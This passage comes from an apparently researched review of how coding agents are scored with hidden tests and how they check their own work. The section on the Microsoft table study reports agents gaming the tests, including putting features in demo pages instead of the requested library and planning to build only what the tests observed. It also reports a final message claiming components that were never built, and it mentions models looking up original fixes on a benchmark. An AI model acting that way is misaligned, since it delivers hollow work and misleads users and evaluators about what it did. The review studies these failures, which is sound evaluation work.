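Aggarwal and Hu's numbers give a rough estimate that the tests in SWE-bench Verified wrongly rejected the best agents' work in roughly a quarter to a third of failures. A leaderboard entry with average pass rates fails about 81 of the 117 flagged tasks and 46 of the other 383, or 127 in all. The loosened tests accepted an average of about 44 failed patches per entry, which is 35% of the failures, or 26% after the correction for leniency.

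Missing information explains a larger share of failures as agents improve, because they solve most of the sound tasks and the faulty ones make up more of what is left. The judges flagged 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the top entries had solved, but 85% of those that none had solved. OpenAI's 59.4% comes from this difficult end of the benchmark.

Missing information also explains far fewer failures on benchmarks whose builders wrote the specifications to fit the tests. Most of the names that Wang and colleagues found missing from agents' code in FeatureArc were in the specifications. A compilation error can therefore look like a specification gap when the agent overlooked an instruction.

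BOBA, the benchmark built from chains of 20 requests, has even clearer cases of hard but fair tasks. Cuadron and Gupta had three models from different developers check whether each task's specification gave a competent engineer everything needed to pass the hidden tests, and kept only the tasks that all three accepted. Agents working without the tests never solved 575 of the 4,404 accepted tasks, so failure by every agent doesn't by itself prove that a task is unfair.

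The three reviewing models had seen the hidden tests, however, so they may have been too generous. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish the hidden requirements its tests assume, its audit results, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. Outsiders could then check the builders' judgement, but publishing the requirements would also show future agents what the tests look for.

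## What agents build when they can run tests but not read them

Callable hidden tests, which an agent can run but not read, are a compromise between showing tests and hiding them. *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study from June 2026, tried them on one large task. Nearly every run with access to the tests ended with an almost perfect score. But in more than half of those runs, some of the behaviour that earned the score was in a demo page, and the library the user asked for either lacked that behaviour or contained an unused copy of it.

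### One table, rebuilt 18 times

The study used GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. The original has about 5,800 lines of code written for React, a framework for building web interfaces, and the new version had to work in Angular, a rival framework.

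The table lets people sort and select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the arrow keys. The user wanted a reusable library, so that other developers could import it into their own applications and get all of these features. This was the most important requirement, and the specification stated it, asking for separate building blocks and explicitly ruling out "monolithic demos". The specification also said that the automated checks covered only part of the required behaviour, and that the React source was the authority wherever the description was ambiguous.

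The hidden suite contained 222 tests that open a web browser and click, drag and press keys as a person would. Each model made three attempts under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Access to the tests | Instructions for checking the work |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | None | Build and test the components against the React original |
| Tests, stricter prompt | Run them at any time and see names and pass or fail | Use the tests as a development aid, not as the goal |
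| Tests, looser prompt | The same | Run the tests, fix failures and run them again; stop when they pass and the work covers the task |

Some test names contained the expected result, so an agent hardly needed to see the tests' source. One name included the height of a cell in the small table, 34 pixels, and another included the size of its avatar, 24 pixels.

### What the scores measured

The tests opened demo pages, each showing the table in a different configuration, rather than calling the library directly. Agents with test access had to build these pages to get any results, and the study scored each run on the agent's own pages.

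Agents without test access had no reason to build matching pages, so the study's author wrote about 28 for each of their six libraries and connected them to the library's code. Claude's libraries scored 165, 177 and 189 out of 222, and GPT-5.5's scored 148, 166 and 173. All six libraries handled sorting, selection and resizing in their own code, and all but one of Claude's also handled arrow-key navigation.

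With test access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other, a GPT-5.5 run under the stricter prompt, never used the tests. It finished in about nine minutes and delivered a library with no demo. The library scored 161 after the author wrote a page to host it. This was in effect a fourth GPT-5.5 run without tests, and its score fell within the range of the other three.

Claude worked much longer when it had the tests. Its runs took 65 to 221 minutes, compared with roughly 17 to 27 without them, and it ran the tests 35 to 114 times.

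The average scores of about 170 and 222 measure different things, so the rise doesn't show that the libraries improved. The lower scores come from libraries running inside the author's pages, and the higher ones from whatever the agent had put in its own. The author's pages also involved some judgement. One originally supplied keyboard navigation that GPT-5.5's library didn't have, and correcting it lowered that run's score from 170 to 148. The author estimates that the remaining errors amount to at most eight behaviours per run, far too few to explain the difference between the averages.

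### Tracing each feature to its code

To find out what the near-perfect scores said about the libraries, the author audited the same four features in all 12 runs with test access. The audit had three steps:

1. Look in the library for code that stores and updates the feature's state, such as the current width of each column. Code that only draws the table doesn't count.
2. Find the demo page that the tests used for that feature.
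3. Count the places where the page calls or imports the library's code for use while it runs. Importing only a type definition doesn't count.

A feature passed only if the library had the code for it and the page used that code instead of its own version. The scoring erred in the agents' favour, since any matching library name counted as a use.

At least one feature failed in seven of the 12 runs:

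| Model | Stricter prompt | Looser prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs | 5 of 6 runs |

GPT-5.5 avoided the problem only in the one run that ignored the tests. But four of Claude's six runs got a near-perfect score and produced a library with all four features, which shows that an agent can use callable hidden tests and still build what the user wanted.

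The looser prompt looks worse than the stricter one, by five runs to two, and GPT-5.5 looks worse than Claude by the same margin. Neither difference is reliable with so few runs. If the prompt had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The looser prompt also changed several instructions, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

Under the stricter prompt, GPT-5.5's two faulty runs contained library code for sorting, selection and resizing, but the demo pages didn't use it. Under the looser prompt, some features were missing from the library altogether. In one run, GPT-5.5 put the entire product in a single 1,758-line file, with no library. In its final message, it still described standalone table components with sorting, selection and resizing, and reported that all 222 tests passed.

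### Switching the library off

Counting references in source code can miss an indirect connection, so the author also tested the verdicts by experiment. He or she replaced a library function with one that does nothing, left everything else unchanged, and reran the tests for that feature. If the demo page depends on the library, some of those tests should fail.

Two runs under the looser prompt show the difference for column resizing. In Claude's, the demo page asked the library to change a column's width. In GPT-5.5's, the library had a resizing service too, but the page never imported it and calculated the width itself:

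new width = max(minimum width, current width + distance dragged)

If a column is 150 pixels wide and has a minimum width of 80, dragging its edge 40 pixels to the left makes it 110 pixels wide. Dragging it 100 pixels makes it 80, because the column can't shrink any further. The code that does this works correctly for any distance and, unlike the lookup table that replaced a C compiler in SpecBench, contains no stored answers. But it is in the wrong place, so a developer who installs the library will never get it.

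| Run | Resize tests passed | After disabling the library's resize function |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, page uses the library | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| GPT-5.5, page uses its own code | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |

Before the change, the two runs had the same score. Disabling the function broke 12 tests for Claude and none for GPT-5.5. The other 17 tests presumably check things that don't require a column to change width, such as whether the resize handle appears.

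The author repeated the experiment on all 12 features whose library code appeared to be unused, and disabling that code changed no scores. As controls, the author also disabled the code for three features that did appear to use the library, and all three then passed fewer tests. Claude's arrow-key navigation, for example, fell from 34 passes to 19. These results firmly support the audit's findings that library code was unused, but they support its findings that code was used less firmly, because the author tested only three of those features. The experiment could not be run on features for which the library had no code.

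Software testers use a similar technique to find weak tests. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) describes emptying whole methods to see whether any test fails. It cites an analysis of 19 open-source projects in which, in the median project, 10.1% of methods could be emptied unnoticed. So human projects also contain code that their tests don't adequately check. The Microsoft result is more worrying because the emptied functions were the product's main features, and the suite had dozens of tests for them.

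Still, unused code isn't necessarily broken. A developer who imported GPT-5.5's resizing service might find that it works. The author could have checked by writing new demo pages for these libraries, as for the six built without tests, but did this only for the run that had no demo. The damage is clear in the libraries with missing features. For those with unused code, the study shows that the score is no evidence of quality, but it doesn't show that they are worse than the libraries agents built without any tests.

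### Validation self-awareness

The author attributes both the incomplete libraries and the unused ones to a lack of "validation self-awareness", the disposition to choose a check that suits the product and run it without being told. A competent engineer checks software the way its users will use it, by opening a web interface in a browser or sending requests to a server. The author found this disposition in none of the 18 runs.

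Without the hidden tests, the agents relied on unit tests, which can't check most of the behaviour that appears when a person clicks and drags. One Claude run considered testing the table in an automated browser, decided that its unit tests and a correctly displayed page were enough, and missed 33 of the 222 behaviours. With the hidden tests, agents ran them repeatedly but stopped writing their own unit tests and didn't check whether the library worked for someone who imported it. An agent that runs a test suite 114 times can clearly check its work, so the author concludes that it lacks the inclination to choose the right check.

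Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two models in the study, as a model that "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back". *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) tells users that they can trust the other model to "check its work". Both descriptions are partly consistent with the study, in which the agents did check their work, often at great length, but checked the wrong thing.

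However, all three prompts told the agent to verify its work, so the experiment could show whether an agent chose a suitable check, but not whether it would have checked its work without being told to. The looser prompt also named the check to use. An agent that ran the hidden tests until they passed was following that part of its instructions, although the same sentence told it to cover the whole task.

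The agents' notes don't make their motives clear either. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to implement only what the tests could observe, which sounds like deliberate gaming. But in another, Claude also set out to find the minimum that the tests required, and went on to build a library that supplied all four features and passed every test. The author sees some evidence of a failure of integrity in such notes, and some evidence of a failure of competence in final messages that describe a library the agent never built, because the agent may not have noticed the discrepancy.

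Other research suggests that agents often check the wrong part of a program. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a helper or stand-in instead. For example, an agent might write a test showing that a new merge function works while the live service still uses the old one. The figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents skip the same check and still succeed.

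The habit also varies between models. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded whether agents ran the demo program they had written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. Two models therefore can't represent coding agents in general. Running a demo is also a fairly weak sign of care, since the agents in the Microsoft study ran theirs constantly.

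### One task and a test that needs a demo

The study covers a single task, with three runs for each combination of model and condition. The author accepts that the study can't show how common the behaviour is among other agents or on other kinds of software, so "seven in 12" shouldn't be quoted as a general rate. The author argues that a small, tightly controlled experiment can still establish that something happens and how, which is reasonable here. The disabling check gives a clear result for each feature it covers, and more runs wouldn't change the finding that GPT-5.5's resizing code was unused.

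The choice of tests is a bigger limitation. Because the tests ran on demo pages, an agent had to build a demo before it could learn anything from them, and would naturally fix any failures there. If the tests had imported the library's own functions, they would have failed immediately when the library was missing. Agents with test access also received Microsoft's demo pages for the React table as a reference, so they differed from the other agents in two ways.

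The author replies that developers of interface libraries normally test them through demo pages. Microsoft builds and documents the original table this way, with pages that import the library just as a customer's application would. An agent that knew this convention should have realised that the page was only there to test the library. Claude's four sound runs show that the set-up didn't force agents to treat the page as anything more.

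This is a good answer to the charge that the test was unfair, but it doesn't show that the result applies everywhere. The agents could succeed without the library the user wanted because the tests exercised something else. Ordinary unit tests import the requested code by name, so an agent would have much less room to do this.

Agents can also neglect a stated requirement when no running score distracts them. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 303 repair tasks, each with an extra requirement based on real code reviews, such as an error message that must name the unsupported data type. Separate tests check the repair and the requirement. Of 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke the requirement, even though the agents had been given it. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, because *SWE-Gate* includes only tasks where a working repair could break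 the requirement. This result makes it harder to blame the Microsoft agents' behaviour entirely on access to the tests. The best evidence that access did matter is the comparison within the study of those agents, where all six runs without tests, and the one that ignored them, delivered a library that did most of the work itself.

### Why hiding the source isn't enough

Hiding the test source prevented the agents from cheating by copying expected results from the test files, apart from those in the test names. The code behind their scores seems to have implemented the behaviour properly, but hiding the source couldn't make the agents put that behaviour where the user needed it.

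Scoring the agents on extra tests they had never run, as SpecBench does, wouldn't have helped much either. GPT-5.5's demo could resize a column by any distance, so it would probably have passed new resize tests if they used the same page.

Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, prove a general version of this point. Two programs that always produce the same outputs will pass and fail the same output tests, so no number of such tests can favour the well-built one. If *G* is the set of acceptable programs, and *H* is the larger set of all programs that behave like the reference, then:

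*P*(*G* after any tests) ≤ *P*(*G*) / *P*(*H*)

Suppose that, before it gets any tests, an agent has a 60% chance of writing a table that behaves correctly and a 24% chance of writing one that also keeps its features in the library. Even perfect browser tests can raise the 24% only to 24/60, or 40%. The proof treats tests as a filter on the programs the agent might have written without them. A real agent may change its approach once it has tests to run, and the Microsoft runs suggest that the change can be for the worse.

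Golatkar and colleagues recommend that users specify both a program's behaviour and its structure, including its modules and the functions that connect them. The Microsoft task already did some of this by listing the components and requiring them to be reusable. But none of the 222 tests checked for reusability, and several agents ignored the requirement.

An evaluator could check that the features are in the library by controlling the demo pages and having the agent supply only the library. The hidden tests would then open the evaluator's pages, which import the library. Disabling a few library functions after each run would take less work and would catch a demo that had its own copy of a feature.

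Controlling the pages took extra work, though, because the task specified the names of the visible components but let each agent design the code that stores selections, sort order and column widths. The six libraries built without tests used different names for that code, so the author had to write separate pages for each, between about 1,200 and 3,400 lines per library. A single set of pages would have failed at the import line for most of them, as with the music player function in the wrong file. To run the same hidden tests on every library, the evaluator would have to publish those names and interfaces in advance.

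## How agents check their work when the tests are missing

An agent that can't run the hidden tests still has to decide when its work is finished, so it often writes its own tests as proxies, like the weak unit tests in *Building to the Test*. It usually bases the expected results on its own reading of the request.

### When the code and the test share a mistake

Suppose the agent working on the music player decides that a bare number means seconds. It writes a `parse_duration` that returns 90 for "90", and then adds this test:

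```python
def test_bare_number():
    assert parse_duration("90") == 90
```

The agent stops because its own test passes. The hidden test expects a `ValueError` for the same input, so the agent scores zero under the all-or-nothing rule. The agent's test would have caught a crash or a later edit that changed the result, but it couldn't have caught the misreading, because the agent used the same assumption to write both the function and the test.

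An agent can also make the same omission in its tests as in its fix. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition repairs the function for other lists, tests only those, and concludes that it has fixed the bug. Asking it for more tests may not help, since it may overlook the empty list again.

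Repeated revision can hide the problem further. When a proxy test fails, the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong, and it can change either one until the test passes. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that revises its code using tests it generated. In most of its failed runs, the final code passed those tests but failed the repository's held-out tests.

Agents' own tests seem to miss errors more often through omission than by repeating the code's mistakes. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate things like how a plate bends under a load. They had model judges examine 249 runs in which an agent submitted an incorrect program. In 28.5% of these, the agent's tests contained the same error as its code. In 73.1%, the tests covered too little, and in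 70.3% the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which a plausible but wrong result can pass. Many runs had more than one of these faults.

### What changes when agents write more or fewer tests

Chen and colleagues examined whether agents that write more proxy tests solve more tasks. They used 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, 3,000 with the standard instructions and 2,000 with altered ones. Under the standard instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files on 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

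Many of the files were closer to experiments than to tests. On the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved after writing test files, those files averaged about 20 statements that printed a value and five assertions. Printing can help an agent see what a program does. But an agent that runs `print(parse_duration("90"))` and sees 90 must still judge whether 90 is right, and if it has misread the request, it will probably accept a wrong answer.

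The six models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether the tests helped. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions for four of them and repeated all 500 tasks:

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent changed its behaviour as asked | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
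| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% (not significant) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. For Kimi, writing test files accounted for a large part of the cost and produced at most a modest improvement.

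That doesn't show that agents can skip checking their work, because Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files with conventional test names. An agent told not to write such files could still try its code on the command line or run the repository's existing tests. This is easy in SWE-bench Verified, where tasks are mostly short bug reports about mature projects with large test suites. But an agent building a library in an empty folder has no existing tests to run.

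The results are also consistent with a real drop in performance. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 points better, so the instruction could have made it fail as many as 32 more of the 500 tasks. Each model ran only once under each set of instructions, and some of the paired runs used different versions of the agent program. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it gained 27 tasks and lost 27. Those changes might be chance, or the tests may have helped on some tasks and misled the agent on others.

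### How much a passing check proves

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared what agents concluded from their own checks with how their solutions scored on the official tests. They ran ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and used model judges to find when each agent first had a complete solution. They then recreated that solution in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it.

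The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time, but they detected only 61% of the incorrect solutions and repaired about half of the ones they detected. The errors they reported were real 93% of the time, but solutions in which they found no errors were correct only 52% of the time.

Bayes' rule shows why a clean result is such weak evidence:

odds of being correct after a pass = odds before × *P*(pass | correct) / *P*(pass | wrong)

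In this study, about 90% of correct solutions and 39% of wrong ones passed the agent's checks, so a pass multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by about 2.3. Suppose 30 of an agent's first 100 solutions are correct. About 27 of the correct solutions would pass, as would about 27 of the 70 wrong ones. A pass would therefore raise the chance that a solution is correct from 30% to 50%, which is an improvement but not enough to justify stopping.

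Checking was still worthwhile. Accuracy rose an average of 25 points from the first complete solution to the final one, and the agents that repaired detected errors most often also had the best final scores.

When an agent is about to stop, a passing test may be almost no evidence that its code is correct. Wang and colleagues looked at the last test each agent ran before finishing a stage in FeatureArc, the benchmark of features that grow over several stages. When that test passed, the code passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for all stages, so a pass multiplied the odds by only about 1.1. The tasks differ from Luo and colleagues', but the timing probably matters too. By the end of a stage, the agent has already fixed the errors its tests could find, so most remaining errors are ones its tests miss.

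Agents also dismissed test failures, usually without checking whether their own changes had caused them. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. The agent had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of these explanations were probably right, since 45% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

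### How well agents write tests when that is the task

Agents might write weak proxy tests only because they treat them as scratch work. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes a benchmark in which the tests are what the agent is asked to deliver. In each of its 90 tasks, the agent has to write missing tests for an important behaviour in a real project. One task asks for five tests of a document exporter, including one checking that a repeat export skips unchanged files.

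The new tests must all pass on the working project and all fail after the evaluator removes the code they are meant to test. Tests can catch missing code fairly easily, so a model judge also compares them with a list of cases that human experts considered essential. The agent fails the task if its tests miss any of these cases.

Scale Labs reports that the top models score under 45%. That figure may predate the benchmark's July 2026 update, which gave newer models more steps and blocked ways that models such as Claude Fable 5 had been looking up the original developers' fixes. The benchmark's paper, *SWE Atlas* (2026), reports that better models write fewer tests, aimed more precisely at what is missing. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of a model, and so is coverage, the share of the code that a test suite runs. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak,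 Langley and colleagues (2026) found that agents far exceeded human developers on coverage, partly by writing more tests, but that the quality of their tests fell sharply as projects grew.

The agents in SWE Atlas can study working code, which an agent writing proxy tests for a new program can't do. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation by giving agents detailed specifications of 165 applications, but no code, and asking for a complete test suite for each. They ran each suite on mutants, copies of the real application with one deliberate fault each, and counted how many faults the suite caught. Separately, they had the same agents build the applications from the same specifications.

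| Model | Its tests that accept the real application | Faults its tests catch | Hidden reference tests its own programs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |

These agents understood the specifications well enough to build most of what they described, and their tests rarely required incorrect behavior. The tests missed faults mainly because they covered too few inputs. For example, in the specification of ast-grep, a code search tool, one command accepts several files. One mutant ignored every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with one and missed it.

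However, the mutants were unusually hard to catch. Egashira and colleagues refined each one to break a single requirement, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test, although the suites typically contain hundreds. Ordinary bugs often break several things, so agents' tests would probably catch more of them.

Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the real application while it wrote the tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults they caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. As in ProgramBench, the agent still had to think of the right inputs.

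### Giving the job to a second agent

An agent that misreads a request may write tests that repeat the mistake. One remedy is to have another agent write the tests without seeing the first agent's code. Tao and colleagues built ExecCritic to do this. A test agent reads the issue and the original repository and writes a test. The system accepts the test only if it fails on the original code, then freezes it. A separate repair agent can use the test's results to revise its code up to five times, but it can't change the test.

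Tao and colleagues kept the repair agent the same, a small Qwen model, and varied who wrote the tests for SWE-bench Verified:

| Source of the test | Issues with a valid test | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model, as a separate agent | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own hidden fail-to-pass tests | – | 69.4% |

A valid test here is a fail-to-pass test, meaning that it fails before the developers' real fix and passes after it. The Qwen test agent had never seen the repair agent's code, but its tests still made the results worse because most were wrong and the repair agent changed its code to suit them. Keeping the agents separate removes one source of error but doesn't make a test correct. After Tao and colleagues trained the Qwen test agent, its tests raised the score to 64.1%.

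Requiring a test to fail on the original code also has limits as a safeguard. It works for a reported bug, where the original code does something wrong, but it doesn't help choose between conflicting tests for a new function. In the music player example, a test expecting 90 and a test expecting a `ValueError` both fail because `parse_duration` doesn't exist yet.

Good tests can still cover too little. When one GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote the tests and another repaired the code, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro it rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although the hidden tests would have raised it to 73.4%. Pro tasks typically have more fail-to-pass tests, and Tao and colleagues suspect that a test focused on one behaviour leaves others unchecked.

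In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tried a separate tester with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. One agent built three small services and wrote tests for them. A second agent, which hadn't seen the builder's conversation or tests, wrote its own tests, first from the specification alone and later with access to the code. The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so Sion and April measured both sets of tests on 46 planted faults. The builder's tests caught 85.1% and the second agent's caught 95.4%.

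One requirement was that a key used to prevent duplicate payments should belong to the user, so that it still worked after the user logged out and back in. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested it. Its tests therefore accepted a faulty version that tied the key to a single session. The second agent's tests sometimes caught this fault.

A fresh conversation may not explain the whole difference. The second agent also used about 126,000 extra tokens per run and received examples of faults that its tests had missed, so it had more opportunity to find gaps than the builder did. The advantage also rests on few cases, since 34 of the 46 faults produced ties.

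GPT-5.5, a model from another company, caught 85.1% of the faults, the same as the builder. Sion and April point out that GPT-5.5 may have been a weaker tester, and other results suggest that the choice of tester matters. In Hamdi and colleagues' experiments, the model that was best at writing finite element programs scored 49.9% on the test-writing measure, while the best test writer scored 82.6%. In an exploratory trial with separate coding and testing agents, the chance that three attempts would all succeed reached 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for any agent working alone.

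Independent tests can also reject good work. Even after Sion and April corrected a fault in their test-running program, the second agent's tests would have blocked a correct service in eight of 15 runs. Only a small share of its tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release.

The least encouraging evidence comes from BOBA, the benchmark of 20-request chains. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to review finished code, half of it correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code, and the GPT models rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code. These mistakes were probably harder to find than Sion and April's planted faults, because they came from real runs in which the author had already submitted the code as finished.

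By contrast, a single reliable message helped the agents. When Cuadron and Gupta told them that a submission had failed its hidden tests, but not why, and allowed one repair, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%.

### Where the expected result comes from

A proxy test adds information when it is more likely to pass on correct code than on wrong code, which depends largely on how the agent chose the expected result. The music player offers several sources:

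| Source of the expected result | Example | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | Run it on "90", see 90, and assert 90 | Later changes only |
| The request | An hour and thirty minutes is 5,400 seconds, so "1h30m" must give 5400 | Mistakes in the conversion, but nothing about "90" |
| Existing code | Turn 45 into text with `format_duration`, parse the text, and expect 45 | Disagreement between the two functions about the format |
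| An agent that has read the request and repository but not the new code | Expect a `ValueError` for "90", because `format_duration` always writes a unit | A misreading, unless both agents share it |

A test whose expected result is copied from the program's output passes whether the program is right or wrong, so it multiplies the odds in the earlier formula by one. The other tests can fail on a faulty program because their expected results don't depend on it. For numerical programs, engineers can often get another independent check by comparing the output with an exact formula for a simple case.

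A project's older tests also help here, because they record what its developers considered correct. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents TestPrune, a tool that finds the functions an issue probably concerns and selects a few existing tests that run them. With these tests, systems that write bug-reproducing tests reproduced 6.2 to 9.0% more issues, and systems that repair code resolved 8.0 to 12.9% more, relative to their earlier totals.

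No source in the table gives the exact wording of the error message, so a second agent would also have to guess it, but it may notice that something is missing. Sion and April deliberately left several points open in one specification, including whether an empty duplicate-payment key was valid. The second agent asked about the key in all five runs where it read the specification first and then the code, while the builder never asked. For the music player, the equivalent would be to ask the user whether "90" is malformed and what the error should say.

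## Whether training with withheld tests teaches habits that fit real software work

The rewards an agent received in training partly determine whether it asks about "90", tests its own reading or guesses. Developers often train agents on tasks scored by hidden tests, hoping the agents will learn to check their work as a careful engineer would. Whether they do depends on how closely the training resembles an engineer's job.

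### What developers can see at work

*NL2Repo-Bench* scores an agent's library by running the original project's tests, which the agent doesn't see in the benchmark's document-only setting. ImpossibleBench lets agents read and edit the tests in its standard setting. Each approach matches part of ordinary development.

A developer who joins an existing project can read and run its whole test suite, so open access is the realistic setting in this respect. An agent without that access is at an unrealistic disadvantage. Cuadron and Gupta's agents gained 4 to 5 points from earlier tests, which gives some idea of the size of that disadvantage.

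New behaviour is different because its tests often don't exist when the work begins. In SWE-bench, for example, the developer who made each repair probably wrote its tests along the way, so they had no finished tests to read but also didn't have to guess which error message someone else had chosen.

Developers can also ask what a request means, and users often volunteer missing details once they see a first version, as many did in the Tencent sessions. Later, a customer or a separate team may run acceptance tests that the developer has never seen. These tests are the closest ordinary equivalent of hidden tests, but a developer whose work fails usually hears why and can argue that the test is wrong, while an agent in training normally gets only a numerical score.

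Cleanroom software engineering is an older precedent for separating the people who write code from those who test it. Harlan Mills and colleagues developed it at IBM, and teams began using it in the mid to late 1980s. Developers worked from a formal specification and reasoned about whether each part was correct. In the strictest version, they did not run the code. Separate testers then ran the program on a sample of the inputs they expected in normal use and estimated its reliability from the failures.

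The Cleanroom precedent supports independent testing, but only together with a precise specification. Cleanroom testers also based their tests on a sample of normal use, whereas the hidden tests in a coding benchmark often follow the choices made in one developer's pull request. If a Cleanroom programmer had been given a two-line bug report and tested on an error message it didn't state, they could not have worked out the right wording.

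### Surge AI's training run

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) make the most detailed case for training with hidden tests. They work at Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight Chinese model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of these, the agent changed a real repository, and hidden fail-to-pass tests checked the new behaviour. In the other 700, it produced something in a command-line environment, and hidden checks inspected the result.

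If a task has *n* checks of the requested behaviour, and *fⱼ* is the result of check *j* on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is:

*R* = *G* × (*f₁* + *f₂* + … + *fₙ*) / *n*

*G* is 1 if every pass-to-pass test still passes and 0 if any fails. An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks no pass-to-pass tests scores 3/12, or 0.25. If it satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 pass-to-pass tests, it scores 0.

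This formula avoids both problems with the simpler rewards described earlier. An agent that changes nothing earns zero, because the pass-to-pass tests can cancel the reward but can't add to it. Incomplete attempts can also earn different amounts, so the model can learn from them. Mehta and colleagues compared eight attempts at each task. If each attempt had a 10% chance of complete success, an all-or-nothing reward would give all eight the same score 43% of the time, almost always because they all failed.

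The trained model scored higher on every benchmark they tried:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After training | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.089 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect. SWE-Marathon tasks require complete systems and allow up to ten hours each, so the rise from one solved task to five is notable, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out chance. The DeepSWE result is also borderline against the published baseline of 31.0%, though the original model scored only 26.5% in Mehta and colleagues' own run. When all five benchmarks are pooled, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance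 (*p* < 0.001).

The model didn't get there by working longer. Its median DeepSWE run fell from 150 steps to 98.

### How its testing changed

Mehta and colleagues then compared how the two versions of the model worked on the same tasks. Both tested often, but they tested different things. One task required default parameter values in anonymous functions, such as `func(a = 1)`, and in named ones, such as `func f(a = 1)`. The original model implemented and tested only the anonymous form. The trained model started with the named example in the specification, then tried anonymous functions and several other variations.

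The original model had made the mistake from the music player example, where it misread the request in the same way when writing the function and its test. The trained model avoided this by taking its test cases from the request instead of from its own code.

The trained model also found ways to check results when it had no reference program. One task was to write a solver for a two-dimensional equation. The original model assumed that the problem was effectively one-dimensional and built its test data on the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional answer, worked out which input should produce it, and ran the solver on that input. This exposed an instability before the model submitted the program.

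On another task, the trained model had to write a decompressor for the Zstandard format but had no compressed files to try it on, so it wrote a compressor too and checked that the decompressor recovered the original data. That test is weaker, because an agent that misunderstood the format could build the same mistake into both programs.

Mehta and colleagues argue that hidden graders encourage these habits. An agent that can't see the tests has to decide what to check, and one that checks the stated requirements catches more of its own mistakes and earns more reward.

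The examples fit that explanation, but most come from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed. The trained model's checks will usually look better on such tasks, however it behaves on others. Mehta and colleagues don't report how often either model tests the requirements across all tasks, including those the trained model failed.

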